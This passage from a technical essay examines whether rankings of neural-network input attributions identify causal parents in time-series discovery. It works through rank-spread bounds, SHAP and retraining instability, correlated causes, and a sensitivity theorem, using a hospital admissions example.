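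$$p = \frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{0.8}{0.3}\right) \approx 0.77.$$

The first input has rank 2 in 77% of samples and rank 1 in the rest, so its mean rank is 1.77 and its rank spread is $\sqrt{0.77 \times 0.23} \approx 0.42$. The second input has a mean rank of 1.23 and the same spread.

For other weights and standard deviations, the ratio 0.8/0.3 becomes $|w_1|\sigma_1 / (|w_2|\sigma_2)$. The formula depends only on this ratio, not on why the model has those weights. At the hospital, inhaler sales have a weight of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 2.24, and pollen has 1.0 for both. The ratio is 2.68, almost the same as 0.8/0.3, so sales outrank pollen on 77% of days and the two-way rank spread is again 0.42. But inhaler sales don't cause admissions. An analyst with only the two sets of ranks could not tell which of the two leading inputs is a parent.

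Standardising the inputs first would not help, because a network trained on rescaled sales would learn a weight of 2.68 and the product would be unchanged.

With temperature back in the picture, the long-run figures for the hospital's forecaster are:

| Input | Parent of admissions? | Mean rank | Rank spread across days | Ratio, with ranks numbered from 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inhaler sales | No | 2.66 | 0.64 | 2.6 |
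| Pollen | Yes | 1.93 | 0.68 | 1.4 |
| Temperature | Yes | 1.41 | 0.59 | 0.7 |

Sales have the highest mean rank, vary less in rank than pollen, and also come first on the combined measure. If anything, the spread makes the mistake of ranking sales first look slightly more trustworthy.

The formula also ignores absolute size. Weights of 0.02 and 0.0075 have the same ratio as 0.8 and 0.3, so they give the same 77% and the same 0.42. When none of a target's candidates is a parent, the network may still learn a few tiny weights from noise in the training data. One of these could be several times larger than the rest, in which case its candidate would rank first fairly consistently, and only the raw score would show that it hardly matters.

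### How the mean limits the spread

When only two candidates are ranked, each rank is 1 or 2, so a candidate with mean rank $m$ always has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{(2-m)(m-1)}$. The standard deviation therefore adds no information beyond the mean.

With more candidates the mean no longer fixes the spread, but it does cap it. Suppose ranks run from 1 to $n$ and a candidate has rank $R$ in some sample. Both $n - R$ and $R - 1$ are at least zero, so

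$$(n-R)(R-1) \ge 0, \qquad \text{which rearranges to} \qquad R^2 \le (n+1)R - n.$$

Averaging over samples and subtracting $m^2$ from both sides gives the variance on the left:

$$\operatorname{Var}(R) \le (n+1)m - n - m^2 = (n-m)(m-1).$$

So the rank spread is at most $\sqrt{(n-m)(m-1)}$. With ten candidates, a mean rank of 5.5 allows a spread of up to 4.5, which happens when the candidate is first in half the samples and last in the other half. A mean of 9.5 allows at most 2.06. A candidate with completely random ranks has a spread of 2.87. Any candidate with a mean rank above about 8.96 must have a smaller spread than that, whatever the data or model, because its rank can't exceed 10 and can't often fall far below its mean.

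The bound is fairly loose (at a mean of 9.2 it allows 2.56, and the steadiest candidates in the linear dataset have 1.3). A second effect matters more in practice. Consider the best possible case, where a target's $k$ parents outrank all its other candidates in every single sample. Suppose the parents are equally strong and swap places at random among the top $k$ positions, and the non-parents do the same in the positions below. With ten candidates, this gives:

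| Number of parents | Parents: mean rank | Parents: spread | Non-parents: mean rank | Non-parents: spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.5 | 0.50 | 4.5 | 2.29 |
| 3 | 9.0 | 0.82 | 4.0 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 8.0 | 1.41 | 3.0 | 1.41 |
| 8 | 6.5 | 2.29 | 1.5 | 0.50 |

The ranking in every row is causally correct, but the parents' ranks vary less than the non-parents' only when parents are in the minority. With eight parents among ten candidates, the ranks of the two non-parents vary far less than those of the parents. The spread in a candidate's rank here mostly reflects how many other candidates are at the same level.

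Wang and colleagues' simulations are designed to average three parents per target, so most of the ten candidates are non-parents. Target D in their linear dataset, which has two leading candidates, is close to the first row of the table. The other eight candidates have an average mean rank of 4.6 and an average spread of 2.3, nearly what random shuffling in the bottom eight positions would produce. The top two have a spread larger than 0.50, as expected, because in some samples their input is near zero and their score drops sharply.

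This also means that two equally real edges can receive different "confidence" only because their target variables have different numbers of parents. If a variable has two equal parents, each gets a mean rank of 9.5 and a spread of 0.50. If it has four, each gets a mean rank of 8.5 and a spread of 1.12, because they share the top four positions.

In the published results, rank spread tends to fall as mean rank rises. The correlation between them is −0.80 among the fourteen leading candidates in the linear data and −0.95 among the fifteen candidates with the highest means in the nonlinear data. With raw scores, the standard deviation rises with the mean. Ranking the scores reverses this relationship but doesn't remove it, which largely explains why adding the spread did not improve the graphs.

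Dividing the mean rank by the spread also gives a result that depends on whether ranks start at 0 or 1, which should not affect a measure of confidence. Suppose one candidate has a mean rank of 8 and a spread of 2, and another has a mean rank of 3 and a spread of 0.7. If ranks start at 1, the ratios are 4.0 and 4.3, so the second candidate scores higher. If they start at 0, the means become 7 and 2, the ratios become 3.5 and 2.9, and the first candidate scores higher.

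The spread carries some information beyond the mean, mainly in the middle of the ranking. A candidate with a mean of 5.5 might rank fifth or sixth every time, with a spread of 0.5, or it might alternate between first and last, with a spread of 4.5. The model uses the input very differently in these two cases, but the steady candidate isn't obviously more likely to be a parent, because the other could be a cause that acts strongly under some conditions and not at all under others.

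### Steady extremes in other rankings

Statisticians know this pattern well from other rankings. In *Modeling the variability of rankings*, Hall and Miller (2010) observe that the top of a ranking often stays the same while the middle changes. In one international ranking of universities, Harvard came first every year from 2005 to 2008, while New York University came 56th, 43rd, 49th and 40th. Their explanation is that noise seldom reorders scores at the extremes because these tend to be further apart than scores in the middle.

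Their work is also the best support for taking a steady top rank seriously. In their model, each item has a true value, and the data give a noisy version of it. If the true values have a normal or similarly light-tailed distribution, the number of top positions that are correct grows roughly as the fourth root of the sample size, slightly faster or slower depending on the exact distribution, and hardly depends on how many items there are. Doubling the number of correct positions therefore takes roughly sixteen times as much data. In a study of 2,000 genes and 62 colon tissue samples, the average gene's 90% interval for rank covered about 1,400 places, but the top four genes were much steadier than the others, which would help a biologist with money to follow up on four genes.

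However, the top positions are correct only for the quantity being ranked. The genes are ranked by how strongly their activity differs between tumours and normal tissue. A gene could differ strongly because the tumour changed its activity, and it would still rank at the top in dataset after dataset.

A basketball example in *Least squares for cardinal paired comparisons data* (2024) shows how a narrow interval can depend on what the model leaves out. The paper ranks teams from game results and repeats the ranking on 200 resampled datasets. Here, too, ranks vary more for middling teams than for the best and worst. In a model without covariates (additional explanatory variables), the middle half of the Boston Celtics' ranks ran from first to second. In the full model, which the paper prefers on statistical grounds, it ran from second to seventh. For the Oklahoma City Thunder, the same range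 was 11th to 19th without covariates and third to sixth in the full model. Resampling the games could not reveal the problem with the first model, because every resampled dataset went through that same model.

Both of these studies repeat the ranking on new or resampled data, whereas Wang and colleagues compare samples within a single trained network. This difference matters for any measure called confidence. When Hall and Miller ranked universities by their papers in *Nature*, one year of data was enough to be reasonably sure only of Harvard's place, and fifteen years were enough for the top four. Their intervals shrank as they added data. The rank spread across samples doesn't shrink as more are added. In the example with weights of 0.8 and 0.3, it is about 0.42 after either a hundred samples or a million.

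The uncertainty about the mean rank does shrink with more samples. For $N$ independent samples, it is the spread divided by $\sqrt{N}$, which comes to 0.004 after 10,000 samples. An analyst could then be practically certain that the first input has the higher mean rank in this network, even though the second still outranks it in 23% of samples. The spread describes how the scores vary from one sample to the next, so it would be a mistake to read it as doubt about the first input's lead. The real sources of doubt (a different training run, a different dataset, a missing variable) don't enter the calculation.

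### The case for ranks

Ranking the scores can still be a good idea. The best argument for Wang and colleagues' approach is that ranks make edges comparable when their raw scores are on different scales. Suppose the hospital also forecasts calls to the regional ambulance service, which number in the thousands, and nobody rescales the data. Scores for the ambulance forecast would be perhaps a hundred times larger than those for admissions. A global rule based on raw scores would then fill the graph with arrows into ambulance calls and might leave none into admissions. Ranking within each target removes this problem. It also limits the influence of a single unusual day, since a score a thousand times larger than usual can only get the top rank.

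Those are good reasons to use the mean rank, and the global rule needs a common scale. Shares of each target's total score would also provide one, and would preserve the difference between a candidate that dominates the forecast and one that barely ranks first. Someone who prefers ranks should probably report the raw scores too, because even a target with no real parents has a candidate in first place.

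## What makes rankings vary, and why a correct model can give unstable ones

Ranks can vary from sample to sample within one network, as in Wang and colleagues' analysis. They can also change when someone retrains the network, collects new records or simply reruns the attribution software. These changes have different causes, so a ranking that is stable in one of these respects can be unstable in another.

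### Four sources of variation

| What changes between repetitions | What stays the same | What a low rank spread shows |
|---|---|---|
| The input, such as the day at the hospital | The network and the attribution method | The network relies on its inputs in a similar order in every case |
| The random draws of the attribution software | The network and the input | The software drew enough samples to settle the order |
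| The random seed for training | The training data | The order doesn't depend on luck during training |
| The training data, drawn again from the same population | The training procedure | The dataset is large enough for the order to recur in another one like it |

Unlike a change of environment, these repetitions don't alter the process that produces the data. For example, a second sample of hospital records contains the effects of the same wildfire smoke as the first.

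The law of total variance splits the overall variance of a rank into one part per source. Let $R$ be the rank of one candidate, $D$ the training dataset, $S$ the training seed and $X$ the input. Then

$$\operatorname{Var}(R) = \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}\bigl(E[R \mid D]\bigr)}_{\text{dataset}} + \underbrace{E\bigl[\operatorname{Var}(E[R \mid D,S] \mid D)\bigr]}_{\text{seed}} + \underbrace{E\bigl[\operatorname{Var}(E[R \mid D,S,X] \mid D,S)\bigr]}_{\text{input}} + \underbrace{E\bigl[\operatorname{Var}(R \mid D,S,X)\bigr]}_{\text{software}}.$$

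Gradients and relevance propagation involve no random sampling, so their software term is zero. For these methods, squaring Wang and colleagues' rank spread gives the input term for one dataset and one seed.

Suppose the hospital has pollen stations in an eastern and a western district, with similar readings, and an analyst ranks only these two inputs, giving the more important one rank 2. The network ranks the eastern station higher on 90% of days in half of all training runs, and on 10% of days in the other half. Over all runs and days, the eastern station has ranks 1 and 2 equally often, so the total variance of its rank is 0.25. Within any one network, the variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The two kinds of network have mean ranks of 1.9 and 1.1, each 0.4 from the overall mean of 1.5, so the variance between networks is 0.4² = 0.16, and 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25. An analyst with just one network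 might see a mean rank of 1.9 and a standard deviation of 0.3, and couldn't tell from these figures that retraining could reverse the order.

### Rerunning the attribution software

SHAP, the standard software for Shapley values, replaces hidden inputs with values from a background sample, often of 100 rows. A different sample gives slightly different scores. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes two SHAP runs on the same rejected loan application, using the same trained model. The top three inputs were credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration in one run, and savings, checking account and credit history in the other.

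They call this explanation multiplicity, and measured it on four tabular datasets with five kinds of model. For each case they ran the software five times and compared all ten pairs of runs by the distance between the two lists of scores and by the overlap between the top three inputs. They set thresholds for a large disagreement using randomly generated scores and randomly perturbed rankings.

Measured by distance, the share of pairs of runs that differed by more than the threshold rounded to 0% for every dataset and model. But measured by overlap, the top three for a transformer designed for tables differed by more than the threshold in 24% to 30% of comparisons on three of the datasets, and in 49% on the fourth, a credit-scoring dataset called Give Me Some Credit.

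Both results can be true because small changes can reorder scores that are close together. If four inputs score 0.050, 0.048, 0.046 and 0.044 in one run and 0.044, 0.046, 0.048 and 0.050 in the next, their ranking is reversed, but the Euclidean distance between the two lists of scores is only 0.009.

The distance threshold is also rather generous. The researchers' formula sets it at about 0.125 for a dataset with ten inputs, such as Give Me Some Credit. Two explanations whose absolute scores each add up to 0.05 can't be more than 0.1 apart, so they would pass as stable whatever the individual scores were. Only 6.7% of the people in that dataset defaulted, so many predicted risks, and probably many attributions, are small.

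The loan example, from the German Credit dataset, is an extreme one. The input ranked first on average also ranked first in about 96% to 97% of individual runs. On Give Me Some Credit, that figure was 70%, and two runs ranked different inputs first in 43% of comparisons. For several models on this dataset, explanations varied more for nearly certain predictions than for uncertain ones.

An easy way to stabilise the ranks is to use 100 cluster centres of the training data as the background. Repeated runs then agree closely, but their agreement can't show whether they match an explanation that uses the full training data as background. Hwang and colleagues made that comparison too. For a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three differed by more than the threshold in 89% of comparisons with cluster centres and in 6% with random rows. The researchers point out that cluster centres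 define a different quantity, so the difference isn't simply estimation error.

Statistical tests can certify that the software has drawn enough samples. Goldwasser and Hooker's tests guarantee, with a chosen probability, that the top $K$ inputs, and possibly their order, match what the same method would give for the same model with unlimited sampling. *Confident Feature Ranking* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2024) computes confidence intervals for the ranks of average importance scores, where the true ranks are those an infinite sample would give. With enough days of data, this approach would correctly certify that inhaler sales have the hospital's highest average score, although sales don't cause admissions.

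### Retraining and new data

More sampling does not help when the model itself changes. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, separated the effects of sampling and retraining on a breast-cancer dataset with 569 tumours and 30 measurements, which make 435 pairs. When they explained one neural network 20 times with different background samples, 11% of the pairs changed order in more than a tenth of comparisons. Enlarging the background sample from 50 rows to 200 cut this to 4%. When they trained 20 networks from different seeds, 87% of the pairs changed order that often.

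Hwang and colleagues also found that retraining generally mattered more than the software's randomness on their two small datasets, with 392 and 988 rows. The software's randomness mattered more on the two large ones, with about 45,000 rows each. A plausible reason is that retrained models differ less when the dataset is large, while a background sample of 100 rows is equally noisy at any dataset size. Four datasets are too few to be sure.

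Researchers can easily mix up the sources of variation. In Caraker and colleagues' main experiment on the breast-cancer data, each training seed also used a different train-test split, and 37% of pairs were unstable. With the split fixed, 23% were unstable.

A ranking can be perfectly stable across seeds simply because training involves no randomness. XGBoost, a program that builds models from many small decision trees, uses none if the user turns off random subsampling. Fifty seeds then produce fifty identical models with identical rankings. When Caraker and colleagues kept the seed fixed and trained such models on 50 different subsets, each with 80% of the data, 45 pairs were unstable.

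Circuit discovery in language models has a similar problem. It scores the connections inside a model by their importance for some task and keeps the highest-scoring ones as the "circuit". *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) treats a circuit as a statistical estimate. It reruns one method, EAP-IG, with resampled inputs, paraphrased prompts, different settings and added noise, and finds that the circuits vary considerably. A single run therefore gives one of many circuits that the method could have found.

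### Steady ranks for genes that cannot be causes

Rankings of thousands of genes can be quite stable across seeds. Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Integrated Gradients*, trained a network to tell from the activity of 6,941 genes whether a blood cell had received interferon-β, an immune signalling protein. They trained it from five seeds and computed how much each gene's percentile rank varied, on a scale from 0 to 1. Independent random rankings would give a typical spread of 0.278. (A uniformly random percentile has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{12} \approx 0.289$, and five runs tend to give slightly less.)

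The team compared three methods. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline to the input, then multiplies that average by the difference between the input and the baseline. DeepSHAP approximates Shapley values by passing contributions back through the network. Their own method, causal integrated gradients, also uses a graph of which genes regulate which, and passes credit from genes up to their regulators. The table shows the median rank spread across seeds for genes at different positions in a gene network that the program SCENIC inferred from the data.

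| Method | Genes at the top of the network | Genes one step below | Isolated genes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal integrated gradients | 0.106 | 0.103 | 0.110 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.131 | 0.097 | 0.103 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.194 | 0.133 | 0.154 |

Every value is well below chance, and isolated genes are about as stable as connected ones. This would be direct evidence that stability across seeds doesn't distinguish causes from other inputs only if isolated genes had no causal role, and many of them may well regulate other genes. The paper doesn't define "isolates", but the natural meaning is genes without any link in the network. A link entered this network only if it recurred in at least eight of ten runs of SCENIC, so a missing link may just mean weak evidence. The graph that the team supplied to its own method came from a database and linked only 3,792 of the 6,941 genes, again after the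 team had discarded the less well supported links.

Experimenters decided which cells received interferon, so none of the 6,941 genes is a causal parent of the target. Typical genes still kept their ranks far better than chance. These genes are reliable signs that a cell received interferon. Michiels and colleagues wanted to know which genes drive the cell's response to interferon, not what caused the treatment, so this isn't a flaw in their study.

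Stability didn't settle that question either, because the methods ranked different genes highest. Among DeepSHAP's top ten genes, 96% to 100% differed significantly in activity between treated and untreated cells, depending on the cell type, compared with 34% to 52% for causal integrated gradients. The researchers attribute the lower figure to that method's tendency to rank regulators further upstream more highly.

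### Two causes that the data can hardly order

So far, the worry has been that a stable ranking may be wrong. But as with the two identical pollen stations, a ranking can also be unstable when nothing is wrong with the model. Now suppose that the eastern and western readings differ slightly, and that pollen in both districts makes people ill:

$$\text{Admissions} := 3\,\text{Smoke} + 0.6\,\text{East} + 0.4\,\text{West} + 0.5\,\text{Temperature} + \text{noise}.$$

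Both readings have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.98. The best forecast from the measured inputs has a mean squared error of 2.8. (The unmeasured smoke accounts for 1.8 of this, and the noise for 1.) If a network swaps the two pollen weights, its error rises by

$$0.2^2 \times \operatorname{Var}(\text{East} - \text{West}) = 0.04 \times 2(1 - 0.98) = 0.0016.$$

The swapped network is less than 0.1% worse, so training has almost no reason to prefer the right order. Ordinary linear regression has the same difficulty. With $n$ days of data and residual variance $\sigma^2$, the difference between the two estimated weights has variance

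$$\frac{2\sigma^2}{n(1-\rho)} = \frac{2 \times 2.8}{0.02\,n} = \frac{280}{n},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the readings. With 1,000 days, the standard deviation is 0.53, although the true difference is just 0.2. About 35% of datasets would put West above East. To bring that down to 5%, the hospital would need about 19,000 days of records, or 52 years.

The regression has the right form and includes both pollen variables, and its forecasts are nearly as good as they can be. The definition used here only requires parents to rank above non-parents, so the order of East and West isn't a causal mistake. Both are real causes, and an analyst who took instability as a sign of a false cause would wrongly distrust them.

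Caraker and colleagues turned this problem into a theorem. They ask for a ranking with three properties. It should be true to each model, so that an input with a higher score in that model ranks higher. It should be stable, which here means that one fixed ranking serves all retrained models. And it should be complete, so that it orders every pair. The proof is short:

1. Take two models from the same training procedure, and suppose that East scores higher in one and West scores higher in the other.
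2. A complete ranking has to put one of them first, say East.
3. A stable ranking must then put East first for both models.
4. But in the second model West scores higher, so a ranking that is true to that model must put West first. This is a contradiction.

The proof requires only two models that order a pair of inputs differently, which Caraker and colleagues call the Rashomon property. The inputs need not be correlated, but correlation makes such models likely. If two inputs are statistically interchangeable, swapping their roles in a model gives an equally accurate model with the two scores exchanged. Random training then produces either order with probability one half, so two training runs disagree half the time, which is where the 50% figure comes from. In the breast-cancer data, two measurements of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 had a flip rate of 48%.

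Correlation alone is not enough to make rankings unstable, though. In loan data from Lending Club, three pairs of inputs had correlations between 0.50 and 0.86, but none was unstable because one input in each pair was clearly more important. In one simulation, two causes whose effects differed by 0.2 never swapped ranks at a correlation of 0.7, but did so 50% of the time at 0.95. The boundary between stable and unstable rankings is uncertain, since at a correlation of 0.9 and the same difference in effects, the causes swapped ranks 48% of the time in that simulation and never in a second one in the paper.

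To see how common the problem is, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models on each of 77 public datasets, varying only the seed. They counted a dataset as unstable if, for at least one pair of inputs with a correlation above 0.5, the less common order appeared in more than 10% of the models. By this standard, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable.

That figure is easy to overinterpret, because a dataset counts as unstable if even one pair of inputs is unstable, including a pair at the bottom of the ranking. A dataset with 100 inputs has 4,950 pairs. Accordingly, 40 of the 43 datasets with at least 20 inputs were unstable, compared with only 12 of the 34 datasets with fewer inputs. The paper's introduction describes the result as a change in the "most important feature", but the survey did not measure that.

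Sometimes the top-ranked feature changes. In the paper's simulated loan data, which included five correlated kinds of income, 43% of rejected applicants would have received a different main reason for rejection depending on which of 25 models was used to explain the decision.

### Averaging over retrained models

The proposed repair is to train many models, average each input's absolute scores, and rank the averages. For $M$ models trained from independent seeds on the same data, the variance of an average score due to the seed is

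$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}{M}.$$

Caraker and colleagues recommend at least 25 models. This brought the flip rate for correlated pairs below 1% in one simulation and cut it from 16–19% to 3–4% in another. Resampling the explained cases for a single model had no such effect, because the model stayed the same. A method that leaves inputs unordered when their confidence intervals overlap had even fewer flips, but it avoided the contradiction by giving up completeness, ordering only about 22 of the 40 pairs.

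The two tumour measurements were harder. Averaging 25 models only reduced their flip rate from 45% to 30%. The paper reports a rate of zero with 50 models, but the whole pool contained just 50 models. If the averages used distinct models, there was only one possible set of 50, and it could not disagree with itself. By the paper's own formula, a flip rate of 5% requires

$$M = 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

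models, where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two inputs' average scores and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that difference from model to model. For this pair $\Delta/\sigma$ is about 0.15, which gives about 120 models.

If two inputs are perfectly interchangeable, the formula has no finite answer. Their averages are interchangeable too, so either order is equally likely no matter how many models are averaged. The paper's theorem gets an exact tie by assuming a balanced collection of models, in which each correlated input dominates equally often. In practice, an analyst has to declare the tie, for example when the difference between the averages is no larger than chance would produce.

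When averaging produces a steady order, it removes only the seed term from the total variance. The dataset term remains because all the models learned from the same records. If this year's data happen to favour West, the average of a thousand networks will probably favour West too.

Averaging adds no causal information, because it summarises what the models have learned and uses no new data about the town. Suppose the two pollen readings always agree, but only eastern pollen makes people ill because nobody lives in the western district. The average scores will be tied, even though only the eastern reading is a causal parent. Averaging also can't correct an error that all the retrained models share, such as the weight on inhaler sales.

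Experiments can separate correlated causes, at a cost that depends on how cleanly the experimenter can change one without the other. Caraker and colleagues consider two causes with effects $\beta + \delta$ and $\beta - \delta$ and ask how many observations it takes to find out which is stronger. The experimenter sets the first cause to $x$, and the second moves along with it to $rx$ on average. If the first cause is the stronger one, the outcome changes by $(\beta+\delta) + r(\beta-\delta)$ per unit of $x$. If it is the weaker one, the outcome changes by $(\beta-\delta) + r(\beta+\delta)$. The difference is $2\delta(1-r)$, so the required number of observations is at least

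$$n = \frac{(z_\alpha + z_\eta)^2\,\sigma^2}{4\delta^2(1-r)^2},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance and the two $z$ values depend on the error rates that the experimenter will accept.

If cutting the grass in the eastern district lowers pollen in the west almost as much ($r = 0.9$), the experiment needs 100 times as many observations as one that changes only the east, and with $r = 0.98$ it needs 2,500 times as many. But if the experimenter can change one district alone, $r$ is zero and the original correlation between the districts no longer matters.

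### A cause with a switch

A true cause can also have an unstable rank because its effect comes and goes. Suppose that traffic near the hospital affects asthma only when a tunnel is closed and lorries have to drive through residential streets. The tunnel is closed on half of all days, regardless of how much traffic there is. An ideal forecaster might then be

$$f = 3 \times \text{Closed} \times \text{Traffic} + 0.9\,\text{Sales} + 0.8\,\text{Pollen} + 0.7\,x_4 + \dots + 0.1\,x_{10},$$

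where Closed is 1 or 0. Inhaler sales help only because of smoke, as before, and the other inputs are real causes. The analyst ranks the ten measured quantities by the size of their gradients and leaves the tunnel's status out of the ranking.

| Input | Parent? | Rank when closed | Rank when open | Mean rank | Rank spread | Average gradient size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Yes | 10 | 1 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
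| Inhaler sales | No | 9 | 10 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Pollen | Yes | 8 | 9 | 8.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Traffic has the largest rank spread possible with ten candidates. With ranks numbered from 0, the ratio of mean rank to spread is 1 for traffic and 17 for inhaler sales, so the combined score puts inhaler sales far ahead of traffic, even though only traffic is a cause. Yet the gradients describe the forecaster exactly on every day.

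Traffic still has the largest average gradient size, and it would also count as a parent under Wang and colleagues' theorem if the theorem's assumptions held. Ranking each day's scores hides traffic's larger average, because a gradient of 3 ranks only one place above a gradient of 0.9.

A spread this large is a clue, since even random ranks would vary less. A histogram of traffic's ranks would show two separate peaks. If the analyst then splits the days by the tunnel's status, the ranks don't vary within either group.

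Now suppose the hospital doesn't record tunnel closures. The best forecaster can only use the average effect, so it gives traffic a weight of 1.5 every day. If traffic has a variance of 1, the missing data raises the mean squared error by 2.25. Traffic ranks first every day, with a spread of zero, because the forecaster lacks the closure data that would change traffic's weight from day to day.

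## When a predictor's sensitivities identify causes

More samples and more retrained networks can steady a ranking, unless two inputs are tied. Getting from a steady ranking to a causal graph takes four premises:

1. The ranking is precise. More samples, another training seed or a fresh dataset would leave it much the same.
2. The ranking is true to the model. Inputs with higher scores really do move the model's output more.
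3. The model matches the real conditional distribution, which gives the probability of each possible value of the target, given everything the analyst measured beforehand.
4. That distribution depends on all of the target's parents and on no other input.

If all four hold, the inputs that move the model's output are exactly the parents.

Stability bears directly only on premise 1. It can't establish premise 2, because a ranking in reverse alphabetical order is perfectly stable but has no fidelity. Premise 3 can fail in the same way in every retrained network, for instance if they all favour recent time steps, as Wang and colleagues suspect of transformers. Premise 4 concerns the town and which of its variables the hospital records, and retraining changes neither.

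Instability can provide evidence about premise 3. If the inputs vary freely and two retrained networks have clearly different gradients, at most one network matches the real distribution. But if their gradients agree, both networks may have the same error.

### A theorem about sensitivities

The theorem that Wang and colleagues prove gives conditions under which premise 4 holds, and a quantity that picks out the parents. Let $Y$ be the target, say tomorrow's admissions, and let $X$ be all the inputs in the window, with each series at each lag counting as a separate input. For input $j$, define

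$$H_j = E\left[\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial x_j}\log p(Y \mid X)\right)^2\right].$$

Under the assumptions below, input $j$ is a parent of $Y$ if and only if $H_j > 0$.

$p(Y \mid X)$ is the probability density that an ideal forecaster assigns to the observed value of $Y$. The derivative of its logarithm is the proportional change in that density per small change in input $j$, with the other inputs held fixed. Squaring keeps positive and negative changes from cancelling, and $E$ averages over the data. If $H_j$ is zero, changing input $j$ almost never changes the forecast distribution.

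$H_j$ reflects more than changes in the average forecast. Suppose humidity doesn't affect the average number of admissions but makes the number vary more. The gradient of the average forecast with respect to humidity is then zero, but $H_j$ is positive.

### What the theorem assumes

The most demanding assumption is conditional exogeneity. Let $U$ stand for everything unmeasured that affects the target, apart from independent noise. For someone who already knows the parents' values, the non-parents must hold no further information about $U$:

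$$U \perp X_{\text{non-parents}} \mid X_{\text{parents}}.$$

This assumption is weaker than assuming there are no latent confounders. Suppose an unrecorded dry wind raises the pollen count and also irritates people's lungs, making it a latent confounder of pollen and admissions. Pollen is a parent of admissions anyway, so the graph is still right as long as no non-parent carries information about the wind. The gradient for pollen would include part of the wind's effect, though, so it would be a poor estimate of pollen's own effect. Wildfire smoke does violate the assumption, because inhaler sales carry information about smoke even when pollen and temperature are known.

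Another condition is that no variable affects the target within a single time step. Suppose ozone sends people to hospital on the same day, and yesterday's traffic predicts today's ozone. A forecasting model given only yesterday's values will use traffic to predict hospital admissions, so traffic will look like a direct cause of them. Wang and colleagues treat such same-step influences as latent confounders. They suggest adding every possible same-step arrow to the transformer's graph, then removing the false ones with an algorithm such as PCMCI+, which uses statistical independence tests.

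The window must also be long enough to contain every parent. If pollen takes five days to trigger an attack and the window covers only three, inputs that reflect the older pollen count can be mistaken for causes. A longer window solves this but adds more candidates.

The fourth assumption is that effects do not cancel out. In an earlier example, pollen raised admissions directly but lowered them by the same amount by triggering public warnings. A forecaster can separate the two effects if the hospital records the warnings. Otherwise, pollen makes no difference to the forecast, and the graph omits a direct cause. Wang and colleagues point out that exact cancellation is infinitely unlikely unless something forces it. Near-cancellation is a more practical worry, because a tiny positive $H_j$ is hard to tell from zero in finite data.

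The theorem also requires the inputs to have a density on a rectangle, which means that they vary continuously and that no combination of values within their ranges is impossible. The two pollen stations violate this condition because they always agree. The theorem doesn't cover on-off inputs either, such as the tunnel's status, because there is no derivative with respect to them.

### The proof

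The argument takes four steps:

1. The target is a function of its parents, the unmeasured $U$ and independent noise. Given the parents, the non-parents hold no information about $U$ or the noise. The distribution of $Y$ given all the inputs therefore depends only on the parents.
2. Moving a non-parent while the other inputs stay put thus leaves the distribution unchanged. The derivative is zero everywhere, so $H_j = 0$.
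3. Now suppose that $H_j = 0$ for some input. Squares can't be negative, so an average of zero means that the derivative is zero almost everywhere. A function with no slope in one direction is constant in that direction. Given the other inputs, $Y$ is therefore independent of input $j$.
4. If input $j$ were a parent, the graph would have an arrow straight from it to $Y$, and knowing the other inputs would not block that arrow. The graph would not imply the independence found in step 3. By the no-cancellation assumption, the data contain no independence except those the graph implies, so input $j$ is not a parent.

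Without conditional exogeneity, steps 1 and 2 fail, and non-parents can have positive $H_j$. Without the no-cancellation assumption, step 4 fails, and real parents can have $H_j = 0$.

### The Gaussian case

The formula becomes simpler when the target equals some function $f$ of its parents plus normally distributed noise with constant variance $\sigma^2$. The log density is then $-(Y-f)^2/(2\sigma^2)$ plus a constant, and its derivative is

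$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x_j}\log p(Y \mid X) = \frac{Y - f(X)}{\sigma^2}\cdot\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}.$$

The forecast error $Y - f$ is independent of the inputs and has variance $\sigma^2$. Squaring and averaging therefore gives

$$H_j = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,E\left[\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\right)^2\right].$$

In this case, an analyst needs only the gradients of the best average forecast, which a network learns when it minimises squared error.

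The hospital's forecaster illustrates the theorem. If the hospital recorded smoke, the best forecast would be 3 × Smoke + Pollen + 0.5 × Temperature, with an error variance of 1. Without smoke data, the best forecast has weights of 1.2 for sales, 1.0 for pollen and 0.5 for temperature, and the error variance rises to 2.8.

| Input | Parent of admissions? | $H_j$ with smoke recorded | $H_j$ without |
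|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke | Yes | 9.00 | – |
| Inhaler sales | No | 0 | 0.51 |
| Pollen | Yes | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| Temperature | Yes | 0.25 | 0.09 |

With smoke recorded, the criterion finds exactly the three parents. Without it, sales have the highest value of all.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem distinguishes zero sensitivity from non-zero sensitivity. It does not use rank order or rank spread, so smoke, with a sensitivity of 9.00, and temperature, at 0.25, both count equally as parents.

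A trained network's sensitivities will rarely be exactly zero, so someone has to choose a cutoff, and the theorem doesn't provide one. Taking the top $k$ candidates instead still requires choosing $k$.

The score that Wang and colleagues compute is also a substitute for the theorem's quantity. They use a trained network instead of the ideal forecaster, and squared error instead of the whole distribution. Then, instead of the average squared gradient, they take the average size of the input times a modified gradient. With plain gradients, this last change would preserve the difference between zero and non-zero, but it can reverse the order. Take

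$$f = \tfrac{1}{2}x_1^2 + 1.1\,x_2$$

with independent standard normal inputs. The average squared gradients are 1.00 and 1.21, so $x_2$ comes first. The average sizes of input times gradient are 1.00 and 0.88, so $x_1$ comes first. The theorem doesn't cover the modified gradients at the attention and normalisation layers at all.

### Granger causality

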